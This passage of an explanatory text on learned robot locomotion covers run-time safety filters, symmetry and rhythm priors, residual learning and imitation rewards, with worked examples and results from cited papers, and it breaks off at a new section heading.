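A run-time filter checks each command before it reaches the motors, so it can block a dangerous command that a finished policy gives in an unfamiliar situation, which none of these training methods can do.

Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a function $h(x)$ of the robot's state that is positive when the state is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For a joint with angle $q$ and an upper limit $q_{\max}$, a natural choice is $h = q_{\max} - q$, the distance that remains. The filter requires

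$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha\,h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The state may approach the boundary, but ever more slowly as it gets closer.

Suppose the command $u$ sets the joint's velocity directly, so that $\dot h = -u$. The condition becomes

$$u \le \alpha\,(q_{\max} - q)$$

With $\alpha = 2$, a joint 0.1 radians from its limit may approach it at no more than 0.2 radians per second. If the joint always moves at the highest speed allowed, the remaining distance after $t$ seconds is $0.1\,e^{-2t}$ radians. After one second, 0.014 radians are left, and the joint never reaches the limit.

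The filter changes the policy's command $u_{\text{policy}}$ as little as possible:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u\; \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x)$$

In the example, a command of 1.5 radians per second becomes 0.2. Commands of 0.1 or −1 stay unchanged, because 0.1 is slow enough and −1 moves away from the limit. With many joints and many limits, the robot has to find the closest allowed set of commands at every step. If the dynamics are linear in the command, as they are in most robots, this is a *quadratic program*, a standard problem that a computer can solve very quickly.

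The joints of legged robots respond to torque, which changes acceleration rather than velocity. A joint that is already moving fast needs room to brake, so the filter has to act earlier. One common form of the condition for a joint angle is

$$\ddot q \le \alpha^2\,(q_{\max} - q) - 2\alpha\,\dot q$$

If the joint is 0.1 radians from the limit and moving toward it at 0.2 radians per second, with $\alpha = 2$, it must decelerate at 0.4 radians per second squared or more. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* takes the same general approach of applying its conditions to acceleration.

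Filters can also handle limits that involve several joints. The legs of the robot in *Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contain a linkage that restricts the sum of two joint angles as well as each angle alone. A safety filter enforces these limits on the real robot, and the simulator enforces them during training. In *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put a model-based optimiser between the policy and the robot's motion. The optimiser applies hard and soft constraints, which a designer can add during or after training. They tested the method on a six-legged robot on outdoor stairs and snow-covered slopes.

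### What the guarantee assumes

If the condition holds at every instant, a robot that starts in a safe state stays in one, whatever the policy commands. This guarantee is much stronger than a limit on average cost, but it depends on several assumptions.

The filter needs an accurate measurement of the robot's position. If the sensor reads 0.02 radians too low, the joint in the example can end up 0.02 radians past its limit while the filter still measures a positive distance. A margin of at least 0.02 radians would prevent this. The filter also needs an accurate model of how the joint responds. If the motor takes a tenth of a second to respond to a new velocity command and the model omits this delay, the joint will move further than predicted.

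The motors must be strong enough to carry out the correction. With $\alpha = 2$, the joint in the example has to brake at 0.4 radians per second squared. With $\alpha = 20$, it can approach at 2 radians per second from the same distance, which interferes much less with the policy, but it has to brake at 40 radians per second squared. If the motor can't brake that hard, the joint can't meet the condition and the guarantee fails. Designers should therefore account for torque limits when choosing $\alpha$ and $h$.

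A digital filter also acts only at intervals. At 50 commands a second and $\alpha = 2$, the joint covers at most 4 per cent of the remaining distance with each command, which is safe. With $\alpha$ above 50, it could cover more than the whole remaining distance in a single step.

Limits can conflict. A robot that stumbles may have to swing a leg forward faster than the filter for its hip allows, and if balance is also one of the filter's conditions, no command will satisfy both. The designer then has to decide which limit may be violated. Because the guarantee applies only to the quantities in $h$, a filter that covers only joint angles will protect the hip even if the robot falls as a result.

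### When a policy relies on the filter

A safety filter can disrupt a policy that was trained without it, much as the smoothing filters that Mysore and colleagues tested did. If the filter slows a leg during a recovery step, the foot lands late, and the robot may enter a state that did not occur in training.

Training with the filter in place removes this mismatch, but the policy may come to depend on the filter. In the joint example, commands of 0.3 and 3 radians per second both become 0.2. Both produce the same motion and reward in simulation, so training doesn't favor the slower command. The policy may end up constantly commanding speeds that the filter has to reduce. If an engineer later removes the filter or changes $\alpha$, or the filter's model is wrong, the joint may hit its stop at full speed.

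A policy trained with a limit that exists only in the simulator may be unsafe on the real robot. *Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* describes such a limit for a task in which the robot turns its body in flight by moving its legs. When a joint exceeds a safe speed, the simulator permits only torques that slow it down. The real robot has no such rule, so a policy that relied on it to stop the legs would move them too fast.

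One remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to $\lVert u_{\text{policy}} - u_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2$ from the reward during training. The squared correction is 0.01 for a command of 0.3 and 7.84 for a command of 3, so training again favours the gentler command. Engineers must again choose a weight, this time for the penalty, but a poor choice is less dangerous than usual because the filter still enforces the limit. They can also record how often the filter intervenes and test the policy in simulation with the filter switched off.

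The waist of Bora's humanoid would stay twisted even with both the filter and this penalty. It would probably settle just inside the filter's limit, which would keep it off the mechanical stop.

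## What can be built into a controller before it learns?

A penalty lowers the reward for a bad movement, and a run-time filter changes a bad command after the network issues it. In both cases the network can still represent the bad movement, so training may find it. Built-in structure can rule out the movement before training starts. If no setting of the network's parameters can jam the waist against its stop, no reward, however badly written, can train the robot to do so.

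The structure also excludes every good solution that doesn't fit it. Many structures, however, exclude nothing and only make some movements easier to find than others. Researchers call such a preference an *inductive bias*, and a strong enough reward can overcome it.

### Joint offsets instead of torques

An untrained network might give the G1's knee a small constant output. If that output is a torque of 9.9 newton-metres, nothing reduces it as the knee moves, so, ignoring the robot's weight, the knee accelerates until it hits its stop. If the output is instead an offset of 0.1 radians from the standing pose, the PD controller starts with the same torque but reduces it as the knee nears its target. The knee settles less than 6 degrees from where it began.

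An untrained network usually gives outputs near zero. Under torque control the robot then goes limp and collapses, while under offset control it roughly holds its standing pose. Early training with offsets therefore explores variations on standing rather than ways of falling, as it would with torques. The PD controller also recalculates the torque four times for every network output, so the joint reacts to a bump before the network does.

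Offsets alone exclude very little, because a policy can still press the waist against its stop by choosing a target beyond the stop. Capping the offset at 0.5 radians would prevent the motor from holding the waist at 0.785 radians, because the motor always pulls a stationary waist back from any angle beyond the cap. With this cap, Bora's humanoid would presumably have twisted by 29 degrees instead of 45. The same cap on the knee would limit the knee's torque in the standing pose to about 50 newton-metres and rule out a deep squat, so each joint needs its own cap.

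Designers can also have the policy output commands that are further removed from torques. *How does the structure embedded in learning policy affect learning quadruped locomotion?* (2020) describes a policy that chooses the position and velocity of each foot, and a more restricted one that only sets the parameters of a trajectory planner. The planner moves each foot through the air along a curve with 12 control points and times all four legs relative to when the front left foot lands. A policy restricted to these parameters can't leave one leg idle while the other three walk.

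### What left-right symmetry means

Most legged robots have matching left and right sides, but ordinary training often produces controllers that handle the two sides differently. In *Learning fast and agile quadrupedal locomotion over complex terrain* (2022), a physical four-legged robot was less stable on its left side and fell when it slipped to the left at high speed. Mittal, Rudin and colleagues explain in *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies* (2024) that once a small asymmetry appears, further training tends to magnify it.

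Abdolhosseini, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Symmetric Locomotion*, call a policy $\pi$ symmetric if, for every state $s$,

$$\pi(Ms) = M\pi(s)$$

where $M$ exchanges left and right. In words, the mirror image of a state must produce the mirror image of the command.

Suppose a robot has two hip joints, and the command for each hip is half the other hip's angle, minus its own angle. With the left hip at 0.3 radians and the right at −0.1, the commands are −0.35 for the left and 0.25 for the right. In the mirrored state, the left hip is at −0.1 and the right at 0.3, so the same rule gives 0.25 for the left and −0.35 for the right. The commands have swapped, as the definition requires. A waist joint has no partner on the other side, but mirroring reverses its rotation, so a symmetric policy that turns the waist 10 degrees left in one state must turn it 10 degrees right in the mirrored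 one.

A symmetric policy can still produce a lopsided gait. Abdolhosseini and colleagues point out that it may always keep whichever foot started in front ahead of the other. It could also jam the waist to the left if the robot began turned slightly left, and to the right otherwise. Symmetry doesn't force the legs to alternate either. *Augmenting learning using symmetry in a biologically-inspired domain* (2019) notes that the definition covers both a human walk and a gallop in which the left and right legs move together. Symmetry does exclude a policy that is better at a task on one side than on the other.

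### A loss, mirrored data or a symmetric network

*Learning Symmetric and Low-energy Locomotion* (2018) introduced a *symmetry loss*, a penalty on the squared difference between $\pi(s)$ and $M\pi(Ms)$. Like the smoothness terms in CAPS, it belongs to the training objective instead of the reward. A reward for a symmetric gait could be computed only after a full stride, whereas the loss applies at every time step. The loss needs a weight, which the paper set to 4.

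*Mirrored data* needs no weight. The program copies each step of experience, mirrors the state and the action, and trains on both versions with the same reward. But the old policy might hardly ever have chosen the mirrored action, and proximal policy optimisation divides an action's new probability by its old one. If an update raises the probability density of a mirrored action from 0.001 to 0.01, the ratio is 10, and ratios like this make training unstable. Mittal and colleagues divide by the density of the original action instead. If that was 0.4, the ratio is 0.025.

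A *symmetric network* meets the definition exactly, whatever its weights. One inner network $f$ computes the commands for both legs. It receives $(s, Ms)$ for the left leg and $(Ms, s)$ for the right. Mirroring the state swaps these two inputs, so it also swaps the two commands.

Abdolhosseini and colleagues compared these methods on four simulated tasks, with five training runs for each. The table shows how much the movements of the left and right legs differed over a stride, after shifting one in time to best match the other. Lower values mean a more symmetric gait.

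| Task | No symmetry method | Mirrored data | Symmetry loss | Symmetric network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat two-legged walker | 1.06 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Three-dimensional humanoid walker | 2.16 | 1.61 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| The same walker on stepping blocks | Did not learn | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Cassie, a model of a real two-legged robot | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

The symmetric network guaranteed a symmetric policy, but the symmetry loss produced more symmetric gaits than the network did on two of the four tasks. On a second measure, which compares the two legs' torques, the humanoid walker with the symmetric network was less symmetric than the one trained without any of the methods (10.64 against 6.36). None of the methods reliably sped up learning. The unconstrained humanoid walker had the highest final return on open ground, although it failed to cross the stepping blocks in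 all five runs.

Mittal and colleagues found mirrored data the most effective, but they instead measured whether a robot performs equally well at mirrored goals, such as climbing a box in front of it and one behind it. Without mirrored data, a simulated ANYmal usually learned to climb in one direction only, so it turned around before climbing a box behind it and turned again on top. Mirrored data raised its average return from 15.5 to 17.5 and cut the gap between mirrored goals from 1.02 to 0.12. In a cube-pushing task, the gap fell from 2.26 to 0.42, and the robot pushed with whichever leg was nearest instead of always using the same two. A real ANYmal running the policy trained without mirrored data turned so quickly that it often misjudged the terrain and misplaced its feet.

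The explanation given for the loss's weaker results is convincing. If a policy finds a better way to climb forwards, the loss pulls the forward and backward movements toward each other, regardless of which earns more reward. Mirrored data instead gives the policy examples of the better movement working in the other direction.

The choice of method also depends on how symmetric the robot is. Uneven loads and worn motors make the two sides differ. A policy trained with a symmetry loss or mirrored data can adapt to this, but a symmetric network can't, because it gives the designer no control over how strongly to enforce the symmetry (*Addressing imperfect symmetry*, 2023). For most real robots, mirrored data seems the better first choice, provided the initial network weights are small. Mittal and colleagues found that large initial weights produced a less symmetric policy and a lower return.

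### Why a symmetric network may not take the first step

Suppose both hips in the earlier example are at 0.1 radians. The rule gives each a command of −0.05, so both legs move together and the next state is also symmetric. The robot can hop, but it can't put one foot forward. Abdolhosseini and colleagues call a pose that equals its own mirror image a *neutral pose*. A perfectly symmetric policy can't leave a neutral pose through its own commands.

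Real sensors never read exactly the same on both sides, but the difference may be too small to help much. With the hips at 0.101 and 0.100 radians, the two commands differ by only 0.0015. The usual remedy is to start each attempt from a randomly disturbed pose. This worked in most of the experiments, although a few policies still learned to hop.

A clock solves the problem more directly by giving the policy its position in the stride as an additional input. If mirroring shifts that position by half a stride, the mirror image of standing still at the start of a stride is standing still halfway through it. The policy can then learn to lift the left foot at the start and the right foot half a stride later.

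### "Degenerate controllers" in the Edinburgh thesis

Reeve's 1999 doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, *Generating walking behaviours in legged robots*, uses "degenerate" in a different sense from the one used so far. In a *degenerate controller*, the network for one leg is copied to the matching leg on the other side. The term does not refer to collapsed behaviour, which this copying helped to prevent in Reeve's experiments.

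Reeve evolved controllers of 48 artificial neurons for a simulated four-legged robot and scored them only on average speed. In one version, each leg had its own connection weights. In the other, the left and right front legs shared one set and the hind legs another, which left roughly half as many weights to find. Over 50 runs of each version, the most common speed was about 0.5 metres per second with separate weights and 1.1 with shared ones.

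The slower robots generally lunged forward a couple of metres and then stopped. None learned to use all four legs, and Reeve says the best used two and a half. With shared weights, over 90 per cent of the runs produced a repeating pattern on all four legs. Reeve acknowledges that longer evolution might have helped the version without shared weights, but its progress had stalled.

Sharing the weights ruled out gaits with idle legs, but most of these robots still moved partly on their knees. Crawling is stable, the score didn't penalise it, and sharing the weights didn't rule it out because it is as symmetric as walking.

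### Building in a rhythm

Reeve modelled the controllers on the vertebrate spinal cord, which contains circuits called *central pattern generators* that produce rhythmic movement. A cat whose spinal cord has been cut just below the brain can still walk if a simple signal excites these circuits. A stronger signal makes it walk faster and eventually change gait.

A robot's version can be a simple program that keeps a phase $\phi$, which runs from 0 to $2\pi$ during each stride. At every time step of length $\Delta t$, the program adds $2\pi f\,\Delta t$ to $\phi$, where $f$ is the number of strides per second. Each leg follows the same curve with its own fixed delay. In a trot, one diagonal pair of legs runs half a stride behind the other. The legs stay coordinated without any learning, but they don't react to a slope or a push.

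Iscen, Caluwaerts and colleagues (2019), in *Policies Modulating Trajectory Generators*, added a learned policy that adjusts such a rhythm. The command to the motors is

$$u = u_{\text{tg}} + u_{\text{fb}}$$

where the trajectory generator produces $u_{\text{tg}}$ and the policy produces the correction $u_{\text{fb}}$. The policy also sets the generator's frequency, stride length and walking height at every time step. To speed the robot up, it can lengthen the stride with a single output instead of coordinating eight motors.

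A simulated Minitaur had to follow a changing target speed. The policy received seven numbers: four readings of the body's tilt and rotation, the target speed, and the sine and cosine of the generator's phase. It returned eight corrections and three generator settings. A purely linear policy, with 7 × 11 = 77 parameters, learned the task in fewer than 1,000 attempts of at most 25 seconds each, or under seven hours of simulated time. Without the generator, the same learning algorithms produced a walk that couldn't keep up with the target speed, and the walking generator alone couldn't move the robot forward.

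Part of the benefit is memory, because a simple network reacts only to its current inputs and the phase marks where the robot is in its stride. In a toy problem of tracing a distorted figure of eight, Iscen and colleagues found that a clock signal helped an ordinary policy. A policy with a figure-of-eight generator still did better, so the shape of the built-in movement also mattered.

All the slow-walking policies that Iscen and colleagues tried worked on a real Minitaur. At up to 0.8 metres per second, most attempts succeeded, though the feet sometimes slipped. The researchers argue that the generator steers training away from movements that exploit a simulator, since the finished policies usually resemble it, but they didn't count how often exploits occurred with and without it. When bounding, some policies used their corrections to override much of the built-in movement, so the generator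 biases movement without strictly limiting it. A designer who wants to exclude rapid twitching, like that of Sims's swimmers, has to cap both the generator's frequency and the corrections.

### Learning only the correction

*Residual learning* starts from a controller that already does part of the task and trains a network to correct it:

$$u = \pi_H(s) + \pi_\theta(s)$$

Here $\pi_H$ is the fixed, hand-made controller and $\pi_\theta$ is the learned correction. Bora's eventual fix for the failed leg lift has the same form because it combines a designed movement with learned corrections.

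In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) combined a programmed controller with a learned network on a real Sawyer arm, which had to insert a block between two others standing on a table without knocking them over. Moving the gripper to a known position is easy to program, but contact and friction with loose blocks are hard to model, so the network learned to handle those.

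| Starting position of the standing blocks | Hand-made controller | With learned corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Misaligned | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

The arm learned to nudge the misaligned blocks gently into place in about 8,000 time steps, or three hours on the real robot. A network without the hand-made controller learned more slowly, performed worse and tried a wider range of movements while learning, which is hazardous on real hardware. The exact success rates are uncertain because each cell had only 20 trials, but the difference on misaligned blocks is too large to attribute to chance.

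A correction of unlimited size rules out no movements, because the network can learn to cancel the hand-made controller. Johannink and colleagues showed this by adding a constant error to the commands, which the network learned to counteract. Capping the correction rules out some movements, and the hand-made controller determines which ones.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019) uses a simple hand-made controller. At each step, it commands a movement toward the goal equal to the whole remaining error sideways and 0.3 times the remaining error vertically. Suppose the arm carries out each movement exactly. If the gripper starts 5 centimetres above the goal, it is about 0.14 centimetres away after ten steps. If a network adds a learned correction of at most 0.4 centimetres per step, it can never hold the gripper more than 0.4 centimetres off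 sideways, because the controller removes the whole previous error at each step. Vertically, the gripper settles where 0.3 times its error equals the correction, at most 1.3 centimetres from the goal. The network can still choose freely inside this small region, but it can't fix the error if the hand-made controller aims 3 centimetres off.

### A walker with bounded energy

Structure can also restrict a less visible quantity such as energy. Feirstein, Koryakovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning of Potential Fields to achieve Limit-Cycle Walking*, a study from Delft University of Technology, derived all of a robot's torques from one function $\psi$ of its joint angles:

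$$\tau = -\nabla\psi(q)$$

The function acts like stored energy, and the torques push the joints toward lower values of it, as gravity pulls a ball downhill. If the joints return to their starting angles, the motors have done no net work.

For a single joint, every torque that depends only on the angle has this form, so the restriction matters only with two or more joints. Suppose an unrestricted policy sets the torque on joint 1 to $-q_2$ and the torque on joint 2 to $q_1$, in newton-metres. If the two angles trace a circle of radius 0.1 radians counterclockwise in the $(q_1, q_2)$ plane, the motors add 0.063 joules to the robot on every lap. No function $\psi$ produces those torques, so the restricted policy can't learn to add energy this way.

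The Delft robot was a simple simulated walker with two massless legs and motors at the ankle and hip. It lost 0.0166 joules at each footfall. Gravity replaced this energy on a slope, but the motors had to replace it on flat ground. They could do so because the legs exchanged roles when a foot landed, which reset the measured angles to their starting values and made the same stored energy available again. The energy limit therefore applied to each step, not to the whole walk.

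| Learned walk on flat ground | Highest energy (joules) | Work by the motors (joules) | Largest disturbance survived (radians per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original feet, unrestricted | 10.026 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Original feet, restricted | 10.019 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Heavier feet, unrestricted | 10.215 | 1.31 | 0.05 |
| Heavier feet, restricted | 10.062 | 1.48 | 0.02 |

Feirstein and colleagues conclude that the restricted controller performed as well as the unrestricted one. It achieved a stable walk in both cases and used similar amounts of energy, although they warn that repeated training runs varied too much for a precise comparison. But it took longer to learn and afterwards tolerated smaller disturbances than the unrestricted controller. Before learning, the restricted controller with the original feet had survived a disturbance of 0.06 radians per second. The reward did not account for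 disturbances, so both versions lost that tolerance during learning, and the energy limit did not prevent the loss.

### What current controllers keep

Joint offsets have become the usual choice for walking robots. The G1 controller in *FlashSAC* uses them without a clock or any other built-in rhythm, so it has to learn its own, as the policies of Rudin and colleagues did when they converged on a trot.

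Designers still build in symmetry, mostly by mirroring the training data. In *Phase-Based Multi-Gait Learning for a Salamander-Like Robot* (2025), mirroring raised the average reward for diagonal gaits from 4.57 to 6.55. With mirrored data, the robot travelled almost straight along the diagonal without turning, and its gaits matched in all four diagonal directions.

Some four-legged robots still have a built-in rhythm. In *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), one network sets the shape of a repeating wave for the legs. It also sets the weights of a second network, which uses sensor readings to correct the movement. The paper tests the controller on a physical robot, with and without added loads. It also describes CPG-RL, in which a policy adjusts the size and speed of oscillations.

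According to *Res-HIL* (2026), a paper on robot hands and arms, many recent residual-learning systems correct a network trained on human demonstrations instead of a hand-made program. One of them, Policy Decorator, caps the corrections and introduces exploration gradually. *Res-HIL* has a person step in where the base policy fails and trains the correction on those interventions. On humanoids, the base controller is more often a reference motion.

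Fast simulation probably explains why walking controllers need less structure than they once did. The 77-parameter policy needed at most seven hours of simulated experience, and the parallel simulation that Rudin and colleagues used could collect as much in about ten seconds. Learning from less experience matters much more on real hardware, where the robot has to practice in real time.

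## Can examples of movement or an energy cost produce sensible behaviour?

The waist of Bora's humanoid twisted because no reward term covered it. A designer can add a term for every joint, but must then know what each joint should do at every moment of a stride. A recording of a person or an animal already contains that information. An energy cost requires less knowledge, since it relies on the assumption that ugly movements usually waste effort too.

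### Following a recorded movement

Recordings usually come from motion capture, in which cameras track an actor's body. They give joint angles over time but no torques, so a policy still has to discover which commands produce the movement. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, trained simulated characters to do this with the reward

$$r = 0.7\,r^I + 0.3\,r^G$$

where $r^G$ rewards a task, such as hitting a target, and $r^I$ rewards imitation. The imitation reward has four parts:

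$$r^I = 0.65\,r^p + 0.1\,r^v + 0.15\,r^e + 0.1\,r^c$$

These compare the character's joint angles, joint velocities, hand and foot positions, and centre of mass with the recording. Each part is an exponential of the squared error. For the joint angles,

$$r^p = \exp\Big[-2\sum_j \lVert \hat q_j - q_j\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $\hat q_j$ is joint $j$'s recorded angle and $q_j$ its actual one. If every other joint matches and the waist is 45 degrees off, $r^p$ drops from 1 to 0.29, and the character loses 46 per cent of its imitation reward. A twisted waist would need a very large side benefit to survive that. An error of 3 degrees costs less than 1 per cent, however, so small offsets can persist, as they do under the bell-shaped reward for tracking velocity.

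The exponential gives almost no guidance when the character's pose is far from the recording. If ten joints are each 40 degrees off, $r^p$ is about 0.00006, and a slightly better pose barely increases it. Peng and colleagues therefore started each attempt at a random point in the recording, so that the character experienced good poses before it could reach them. They also ended an attempt, with no further reward, when the torso or head touched the ground.

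Without these two measures, characters could also gain imitation reward without performing the movement properly. When a fall did not end the attempt, some characters fell over and mimed the movement lying down. When every attempt at a backflip started from the beginning, the character made a small backwards hop and stayed upright. Its normalised return was 0.730, against 0.791 with random starts, so the hop scored almost as well as the flip. Most of these figures come from single training runs, although Peng and colleagues say the behaviour was consistent when they repeated the runs.

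They also measured how often the characters succeeded at two tasks when one half of the reward was missing.

| Task | Imitation and task rewards | Imitation only | Task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick a target | 99% | 19% | 55% |
| Throw a ball at a target | 75% | 5% | 93% |

When trained with only the task reward, the throwing character ran to the target with the ball in its hand. Adding a recording of a baseball pitch as an example prevented this, but the success rate fell by 18 percentage points.

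### Scoring style instead of poses

A tracking reward compares the present pose with a recorded frame, so it requires a rule for choosing that frame. *DeepMimic* uses a clock that advances steadily, so a character that stumbles can't pause the recording while it recovers. Using many recordings also requires a way to choose which one to follow.

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP* ("adversarial motion priors"), replaced the frame-by-frame comparison with a second network, the *discriminator*. It receives features of two successive states, $s$ and $s'$, and learns to output 1 if they come from the recordings and −1 if they come from the policy. Its training minimises

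$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{recordings}}\big[(D(s,s')-1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[(D(s,s')+1)^2\big] + \frac{w}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{recordings}}\big[\lVert\nabla D(s,s')\rVert^2\big]$$

The last term, with $w = 10$, penalises a discriminator whose output changes steeply around the recorded movements. Without it, performance fluctuated widely during training. The policy then earns a style reward of

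$$r^S = \max\big[0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(D(s,s')-1)^2\big]$$

An output of 1 earns the full reward of 1, an output of 0 earns 0.75, and an output of −1 earns nothing. The designer adds this reward to an ordinary task reward.

Unlike the learned judges discussed earlier, the discriminator keeps training on the policy's latest movements. If the policy finds an unnatural movement that scores well, the next updates label that movement −1 and its score falls. This gives some protection against a fixed loophole, but only if the discriminator's inputs show how the movement differs from the examples. Peng and colleagues found that these inputs had to include velocities. Without them, a character that should have learned to roll held a fixed pose on the ground.

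On single recordings, tracking was more accurate than the discriminator for 18 of 20 movements. The discriminator is more useful with a large, unsorted collection. Trained on 56 clips of walking, jogging and running, a simulated humanoid walked at 1 metre per second, jogged at 2.5 and ran at about 4.5 without being told which clip to use. When trained only on walking clips, it never learned to run and missed the higher target speeds. Its normalised return was 0.46, against 0.90 with the full collection.

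### Four and a half seconds of a dog

In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) tried the method on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. They fitted 4.5 seconds of recordings of a German Shepherd to the robot's body and used them to train a discriminator. The discriminator's style reward replaced 13 hand-tuned terms in the reward of Rudin and colleagues, leaving only the terms for following the commanded velocity and turning rate. For comparison, they also trained one policy with the hand-tuned terms and another with no style reward.

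They compared the policies in simulation by speed and by *cost of transport*, which is the motors' mechanical power divided by the product of the robot's weight and speed. Only positive power counts, so braking by a motor doesn't reduce the total.

| Commanded speed (m/s) | Dog recordings: speed, cost | Hand-tuned terms: speed, cost | No style reward: speed, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36, 1.07 | 0.41, 1.54 | 0.42, 14.03 |
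| 0.8 | 0.77, 0.93 | 0.88, 1.37 | 0.82, 8.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.11, 1.02 | 1.28, 1.40 | 1.22, 6.05 |
| 1.6 | 1.52, 1.12 | 1.67, 1.41 | 1.61, 5.18 |

The task reward measured how closely a policy matched the commanded speed, and the policy with no style reward did this best at three of the four speeds. But it moved by vibrating its feet violently against the ground, and the team considered it too dangerous to try on the robot.

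The policy trained on dog recordings used 21 to 32 per cent less energy per unit of distance than the one trained with a hand-tuned reward, though it moved 4 to 10 per cent more slowly than commanded. On the real A1, it switched from a pace, in which the legs on one side swing together, to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second. Escontrela and colleagues attribute the low energy use to the efficient gaits that dogs have evolved. The evidence is indirect, because the hand-tuned reward penalised torque but had no term for mechanical power. A well-chosen power penalty might have saved as much energy.

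### What current humanoid trackers still penalise

In *BeyondMimic*, Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025) returned to tracking for the Unitree G1. Policies trained with the same settings performed cartwheels, sprints and jumps with a 360-degree spin on the real robot, mostly as excerpts from recordings about three minutes long. In simulation, the policies completed all 25 of the long recordings the team selected.

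Unlike in *DeepMimic*, the reward shifts the target poses for the robot's limbs when the robot drifts, and turns them to match its heading. If a push moves the robot half a metre sideways, it can then continue the movement in the right style instead of lunging back to its old position. Training also differs from *DeepMimic* by spending more time on the seconds of a recording where the robot often fails. This allowed policies for three long recordings to succeed within 10,000 training iterations. Without it, they still failed after 30,000, at a cartwheel, a spinning jump and a balancing pose.

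The reward still penalises joints that go beyond their soft limits, abrupt changes in the commands and collisions between body parts. Examples can't easily replace the penalty on abrupt changes, because a recording shows how the body moves but not how the motors should produce the movement. A heavy limb averages out rapid switching, so smooth and jittery commands can reproduce the recorded movement almost equally well.

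Imitation alone can also fail to keep contact forces low enough. Stępień and colleagues found that a policy trained this way made the real Solo-12 jump when it reached its target. The motor drivers sometimes couldn't follow such high accelerations, and the robot shut down. Their limit on foot forces, described earlier, made the motion gentler. When the robot imitated dog recordings in simulation, the limit cut the time spent above the permitted force from 1.70 to 0.14 per cent, but the average error in reaching a target with one foot rose from 20 to 27 centimetres.

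### A reference the robot cannot perform

A reference movement can also be impossible to follow. Bora designed the leg-lift movements for the simulated humanoid by hand, and they kept every joint within its limits. In the lifted pose, however, the robot's centre of mass was 0.21 metres to the side of its supporting foot, so any robot that held the pose would topple.

A policy trained on such a reference learns the highest-scoring movement that doesn't end in a fall, which may be a different kind of movement. Suppose accurate tracking earns a reward of 1 per step but makes the robot fall after half a second, or 25 steps. Keeping both feet on the floor earns only 0.6 per step but can last the full ten-second attempt. Without discounting, the totals are 25 and 300, so the robot should learn to keep both feet on the floor.

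Bora tried seven changes to the rewards, the starting states and the exploration. Each one changed the quantity it targeted, but the robot never stood on one leg with the exploration noise off. Extra reward terms can only change which feasible movement scores best, so they can't help if the desired movement is infeasible.

The repair took little calculation. Rolling the supporting leg sideways moved the centre of mass by about 0.0095 metres per degree, so covering 0.21 metres required about 22 degrees. Bora used 20 degrees, which left an offset of 0.02 metres, and rolled the ankle the other way to keep the sole flat. The corrected movement then went directly into the joint targets:

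$$q^* = q_0 + 0.5\,a + r(t)$$

Here $q_0$ is the default pose, $a$ is the policy's output and $r(t)$ is the reference. This is residual learning, with the reference in place of a hand-made controller.

Both parts of the repair seem to have been necessary, because reward alone had not taught the policy to roll sideways. The balance check uses ordinary mechanics and works only for slow movements. A runner's centre of mass is often outside the supporting foot, so for fast movements a designer has to test the reference movement in a simulator instead.

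A recorded movement is feasible for the person or animal that performed it, but may not be for a robot with different proportions, masses and motors. Training can sometimes compensate for these differences. In *DeepMimic*, Peng's team copied a 45-kilogram humanoid's joint angles onto a 170-kilogram model of the robot Atlas, and new policies learned to run and do backflips with no other change to the recordings.

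Stępień and colleagues had less success on hardware. They fitted dog recordings to Solo-12 by matching the positions of its feet and shoulders, without checking the forces involved. Every training method produced a working policy in simulation, but none could balance the real robot long enough to complete the task. They suspect that the dog's narrow stance left so little room for error that differences between the simulator and the robot were enough to make it lose its balance. Escontrela and colleagues succeeded with dog recordings on a different robot, so some four-legged robots can perform dog movements. But success in simulation is weak evidence that a particular robot can perform a particular reference motion.

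### Why a few movements can satisfy a discriminator

A discriminator scores one short transition at a time, so it can detect an unnatural step but not whether the policy has left out other movements. Peng and colleagues acknowledge in *AMP* that a policy trained on a varied collection of movements tends to imitate only a small part of it, even when other movements would suit the task better. This problem, called *mode collapse*, is common in networks trained against a discriminator.

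In theory, the style reward does discourage it. Let $m$ be how often a transition occurs in the recordings and $p$ how often the policy produces it. Ignoring the steepness penalty, the discriminator that minimises the training objective is

$$D = \frac{m - p}{m + p}$$

If the policy reproduces the whole collection of recordings in the right proportions, $D$ is zero everywhere and the style reward is 0.75. If half the recordings show walking and half show running, but the policy only walks, then $m$ is half of $p$ for walking transitions, so $D$ is −1/3 and the reward drops to 0.56. Running transitions would earn the full reward of 1, because the policy never produces them.

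But the policy has to run well to collect that reward. Its first attempts at running will look like neither walking nor running, so they earn close to zero and training discourages them. A policy can therefore settle on walking even though the reward favours a wider range. The same thing can happen with a single recording. One of Peng's characters, trained on a front flip, shuffled forwards to avoid falling.

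Stępień and colleagues adapted a method that gives the policy a code as an extra input and adds a reward when another network can work out the code from the resulting movement. A policy that walks regardless of the code earns little of this reward. The method helped only partly. With a newer type of discriminator, most policies for a simulated H1 humanoid failed to switch between walking and reaching throughout the attempt.

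### Charging for energy

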